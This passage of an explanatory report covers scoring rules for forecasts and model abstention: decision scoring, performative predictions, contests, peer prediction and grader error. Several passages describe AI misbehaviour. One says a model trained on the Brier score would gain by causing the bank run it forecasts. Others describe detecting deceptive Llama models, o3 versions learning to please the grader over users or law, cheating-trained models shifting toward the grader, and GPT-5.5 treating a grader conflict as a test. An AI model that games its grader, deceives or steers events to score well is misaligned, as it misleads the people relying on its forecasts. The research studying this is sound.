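|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Answering never pays | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect, which agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining changed the model's behavior, but not enough. Abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should have declined every question, but it still gave two-thirds of its right answers.

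In Moon's prompts, t is itself the reward for abstaining, and raising it made no difference. Moon suggests that both results make sense if models respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns.

Zong and colleagues also combined payoffs with a request for stated confidence and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They scored the results by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers given and subtracting 1, so indiscriminate abstention scores 0. Across five models and three sets of questions, the full prompt scored highest in 14 of 15 cases. The prompt is useful for making a model abstain more selectively, but it doesn't make the model follow a particular threshold. When both methods answered the same share of questions with GPT-5 mini, filtering by stated confidence scored slightly higher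 than the prompt, at 0.48 against 0.44.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest model they tested is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from March 2026. AA-Omniscience ranks current models, but it uses one fixed penalty, so it can't show whether they would respond to a different one. The trend with size suggests that the leading models would do better than Moon's models, but a business that relies on a stated threshold should run the audit itself.

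### How wording and grading change the result

Moon tried several wordings of the rule at a threshold of 75% on the same questions and checkpoints.

| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Plain rule | 20% |
| Plain rule, after a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Shorter paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| Rule stated as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Paraphrase that names "I don't know" and its score | 35% |
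| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Plain rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

An auditor who tried only one of these could conclude that the models were reckless or very cautious. Kumaran and colleagues had the same problem with Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds under the prompt they used for GPT-4o. They wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt with another model's help and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but it might not do so with the wording a customer chooses.

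The choice of grading method can also create an effect. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted any reply that didn't commit to an answer as an abstention, whether or not the abstention was explicit. A simpler program looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. Under the plain rule, the program found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because these models rarely abstained explicitly. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language-model grader agreed with the final human-checked labels 97% of the time, and the program agreed with them 84% of the time.

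At a 75% threshold, an early SmolLM3 checkpoint scored higher than a policy of always abstaining, which none of the 12 main checkpoints did. This score was misleading because 99% of the checkpoint's replies had run past the length limit, and the grader had counted many of these unfinished replies as abstentions.

An auditor should test the exact prompt that customers will use, test it again with a harmless change such as a request for brevity, and count unfinished replies separately. Checking a sample of grades by hand, especially where two graders disagree, would catch most remaining problems.

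## When outcomes are missing or depend on the forecast

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that someone will see the outcome and that the forecast won't affect it. McCarthy stated the second assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. But people usually ask for a forecast because they intend to act on it, and their actions can change the event or determine which outcomes anyone sees.

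### Forecasts that steer decisions

Suppose a company can build project A or project B. Its adviser believes that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 5% chance. The company builds whichever project has the higher forecast and applies the Brier score to that forecast alone, because nobody will learn how the other project would have turned out. If the adviser is honest, the company builds A and the adviser's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead reports 4% for A and 5% for B, the company builds B and the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The adviser gains by steering the company towards the project that will almost certainly fail, because its outcome is easier to predict and the company never tests the false forecast for A.

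Decision markets have the same problem. Experts take turns revising public forecasts for each option, and each expert earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. The organiser uses the final forecasts to choose an option and cancels the payments for the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the forecasts in a company's market are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar energy and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

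#### Giving the adviser a share in success

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem while the company always picks the option with the best forecast, according to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). The Brier score is symmetric because it treats success and failure alike. A rule that favours success can work, such as the RLCR reward, which adds a point for right answers to stop models from making deliberate errors. Under this rule, an honest forecast of p earns p² on average, which is 0.36 if the company builds A and 0.0025 if it builds B. The adviser therefore does best by stating 60% for A and getting the company to build it. The adviser still has no reason to be accurate about B, as long as B's forecast stays below A's.

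Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that every rule that gets an honest recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. For example, the company could offer 100 shares that each pay $1 if the project succeeds, at prices of 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. Suppose the adviser thinks A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 5% chance. If she recommends A, she buys the 60 cheapest shares for $18.30 and expects them to pay $36. If she recommends B, she buys five and expects a profit of 10 cents. She therefore recommends A, and the company can infer from the number of shares she buys that A's chance is about 60%.

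Shares reveal only the project's expected value. If the company also pays for an accurate forecast of something else, such as the risk of a very large loss, it gives the adviser a reason to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same outcome. Under the quadratic score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. A company with several advisers must also stop them from selling shares short, because short sellers profit if the project goes badly.

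#### Choosing at random

A company that wants honest forecasts for every option must give each option some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the company will never choose. Any report has the same expected score for both experts, so no score can make the honest report the only best one for each. Chen and colleagues show that any chance above zero is enough if the company divides the score by the probability it gave to the option it chose.

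Suppose the company builds the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. An honest adviser's expected loss is

0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0475/0.05) = 0.2875,

which is the sum of the ordinary losses on both projects. The adviser no longer gains from steering the choice, and stating 4% for A raises the expected loss to 0.60.

Random choice means the company sometimes has to build a project it expects to fail, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to about 57%. It could build the weaker project only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply that project's score by 100 instead of 20, so the adviser's pay would depend heavily on a rare event. Advisers may also doubt that the company would follow through and build the weaker project. Random choice therefore suits low-stakes, repeated decisions, such as which version of a web page to show,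 much better than choosing a power station.

With two or more advisers, the company doesn't need to randomise. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scores that add up to zero across the advisers, and has the company judge each option by the most favourable forecast given for it. An adviser who understates A's prospects then can't mislead the company if another adviser reports them honestly. Steering the company to a more predictable project doesn't raise an adviser's score either, because it also makes the other advisers' forecasts easier. In every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no adviser gains by departing alone), the company chooses the best option.

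*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends this approach to the choice of which outcomes to forecast. An adviser can merge "meets target" with "exceeds target" if the difference would not affect the decision, but should keep "minor failure" separate from "major failure" if that difference would. The company still can't check whether it missed something important about the options it rejected.

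An adviser may also have a personal interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers this case. Suppose a company asks for a forecast of demand before deciding whether to build a factory, and the adviser would make $1,000 by selling it the land if it builds. The company can remove the adviser's reason to exaggerate demand by paying the adviser an extra $1,000 if it decides not to build. A proper score then works as usual, but the company has to know how much the adviser would gain from the sale.

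### Forecasts that change the event

Even when nobody is choosing between options, publishing a forecast can make the event more or less likely. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 24% plus a fifth of the probability a newspaper publishes, because worried readers withdraw their money. A forecast of 30% is then correct, since 24% + 6% = 30%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast that matches the resulting probability a fixed point and treat it as the standard of honesty.

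Under the Brier score, a forecaster does better here by reporting 23% than by reporting the fixed point. The lower forecast reduces the chance of a run to 28.6%, which is slightly easier to predict, and cuts the expected loss from 0.210 to 0.207. At the best report, the gap between the forecast and the real chance equals the forecast's influence (0.2 here) times the forecast's distance from 50%, or about 5 percentage points.

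Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has the same weakness. In some cases, the only honest forecast does not get the best expected score. If the way forecasts affect events varies smoothly and at random, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never gets the best expected score.

The incentive can also be dangerous. In another of their examples, a forecast of p makes the chance of a bank run

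p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all honest, because each comes true at the stated rate. But under the Brier score the best report is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 10%. An AI system trained on this score would do best by causing the run it predicts.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, where the forecast had randomly generated linear effects on the probabilities. In 948 completed runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. These are toy models, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be for real banks or elections.

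For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired with a score whose penalties rise exponentially along the probability scale. But if the influence is at most 0.5 and the designer allows an error of one percentage point, the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee penalizes misreports very unevenly. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

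Changing how the forecaster learns is more promising. A developer can adjust each forecast towards the observed frequencies while ignoring the forecast's effect on them. In the first bank example, a forecast of 50% leads to runs 34% of the time. The next forecast is therefore 34%, which leads to runs 30.8% of the time, and the forecasts eventually settle at 30%. In the second example, a forecaster that starts at 50% settles at 10%, but one that starts at 70% settles at 90%. Neither forecaster aims for a particular result, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider safer, but the starting forecast still determines whether the bank's customers face a 10% or a 90% chance of a run.

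In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of this kind and finds a simple class of scores that removes the reason to manipulate events. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats many of the repairs for advice and performative forecasts as interchangeable ways to obtain an outcome that the advice can't alter. Another repair it lists is to score the forecast against a substitute outcome, such as one observed before the decision.

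### Contests with one prize

Many forecasters earn nothing for a good score unless it is among the best. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how users would rate films, and the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why such prizes encourage exaggeration. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she states 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely.

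Real contestants think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty the only best strategy. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser changes that chance by

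(own score − average score of the others)/n,

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. In the example, the first forecaster's chance of the prize is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. By her own beliefs, honesty gives her a 50.5% chance overall, while stating 95% gives her 49.4%. She can't affect the other forecaster's score, so she does best by maximising her own. Simply dividing each score by the total would not work, because the total depends on the outcome.

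The lottery rewards honesty but often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. When a contest covers many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each one and award the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster is almost certain to win if there are enough events, but the number needed can be large. If two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.05, the better one wins 52.5% of the lotteries and needs about 1,100 events for a 95% chance of the prize.

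An organiser who cares more about getting good forecasts than about picking a deserving winner may not need to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which, under one common model of what forecasters know, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the simple average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can make good use of honest reports.

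### When nobody knows the answer

Some questions never get a verified answer, because they are matters of opinion or because nobody available can check. For these, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005, which scores each person's report by how much it helps predict someone else's.

Suppose two critics review a film. Good and bad films are equally common, and each critic forms the right impression 80% of the time. If the first critic likes the film, the chance that the second does too rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. An organiser can use a logarithmic score to measure how much the first review improves the prediction of the second. If the second critic is honest, the first expects

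0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.07

from an honest review and −0.21 from saying the opposite. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, because each critic does best by being honest if the other is.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Both critics could write "good" every time without watching the film. If the organiser still predicts a match with 68% confidence, each critic earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31, more than four times the reward for honesty. An organiser who notices the pattern can predict "good" with certainty before reading either review, and the critics then earn nothing. But if both critics swapped the words "good" and "bad", an organiser who adapted to the swap would pay them as much as honest critics.

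Under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted, and the other rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of employees admit to taking office supplies, but the typical prediction was 20%. On the first part, "yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has taken supplies will usually think it more common than other people do, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the typical prediction.

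#### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to models that may know more than their graders.

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability that one of them would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert repeats the estimate after seeing another model's answer.
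4. The model that supplied this extra answer earns the increase in the logarithm of the probability.
5. The process repeats for every pair of answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training example of what to prefer and what to avoid.

The expert only has to identify which answers help it predict the others, so it doesn't need the right answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models, including the expert, start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large and varied groups.

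To test the training method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, using a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests of whether scores could identify deceptive models, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

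These results are encouraging for cases where only a few models deceive. In the training experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive. The proof covers a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Unlike the organiser in the film example, their small expert could not learn to expect an empty answer that all the models had started giving, because it was fixed during training. Models trained on similar data may also share a false belief, and peer prediction rewards them for reporting it honestly.

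### When the grader makes mistakes

An answer key doesn't solve the problem if the grader applies it badly. Suppose a grader rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones. An answer with a chance p of being right then has a chance p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b of being accepted. A predictor that wants the best score answers when this is above the threshold t, which means when

p > (t − b)/(1 − a − b).

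The table shows how confident the predictor must be before answering pays.

| Intended threshold | Grader rejects 10% of right answers | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| 75% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| 90% | Answering never pays | 89% | Answering never pays |

High thresholds are the most fragile, as they are with faulty answer keys. In an extreme case, a TruthRL model abstained on almost everything under a crude checker.

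A developer who has measured the grader's errors can correct for them by basing the penalty on a threshold of t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b, where t is the intended confidence threshold, a is the share of right answers the grader rejects, and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. For example, if t is 75% and the grader rejects 10% of right answers but accepts no wrong ones, the adjusted threshold is 67.5%. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the penalty for an answer marked wrong should then be about 2.1 points instead of 3.

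The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to anything the model can control. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, but the grader accepts long, confident answers 80% of the time, right or wrong. Training will then favour long, confident answers, and under a proper score the model will learn to state 80% confidence in them.

### When the model aims to please the grader

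A model can learn the habits of a particular grader, or it can learn to work out what any grader rewards and produce that. In their o3 experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that a late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. They also tested preferences with no moral content by training copies of four versions of o3 on invented documents about coding style. In one set of documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones. In another, the preferences were reversed. If a version follows the grader, each copy should use the quotation marks that the grader preferred in the documents it was trained on.

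Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, whether the documents put it in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The models' choices changed comparatively little over training when the conflict was between two of these other authorities, so the later versions were probably not just better at absorbing the documents. The trend toward the grader was strong in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

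Training that rewards cheating makes models adapt more to the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their tests, and measured how far the models' coding style moved towards that preference. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

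The o3 versions had no safety training, so these results don't show how the released model behaves. Developers also can't easily test for the problem by stating the grader's preference in a prompt. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, which may be what it predicted the testers would prefer.

When the grader is accurate, developers can't tell from its marks whether a model's stated confidence predicts that the answer is correct or that the grader will accept it. To find out, they could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training two copies of the model on documents that describe opposite grading errors, for example a grader that accepts a common misconception and one that rejects it. If the copies then state different confidence in the same answer, the model is at least partly predicting its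 grader.
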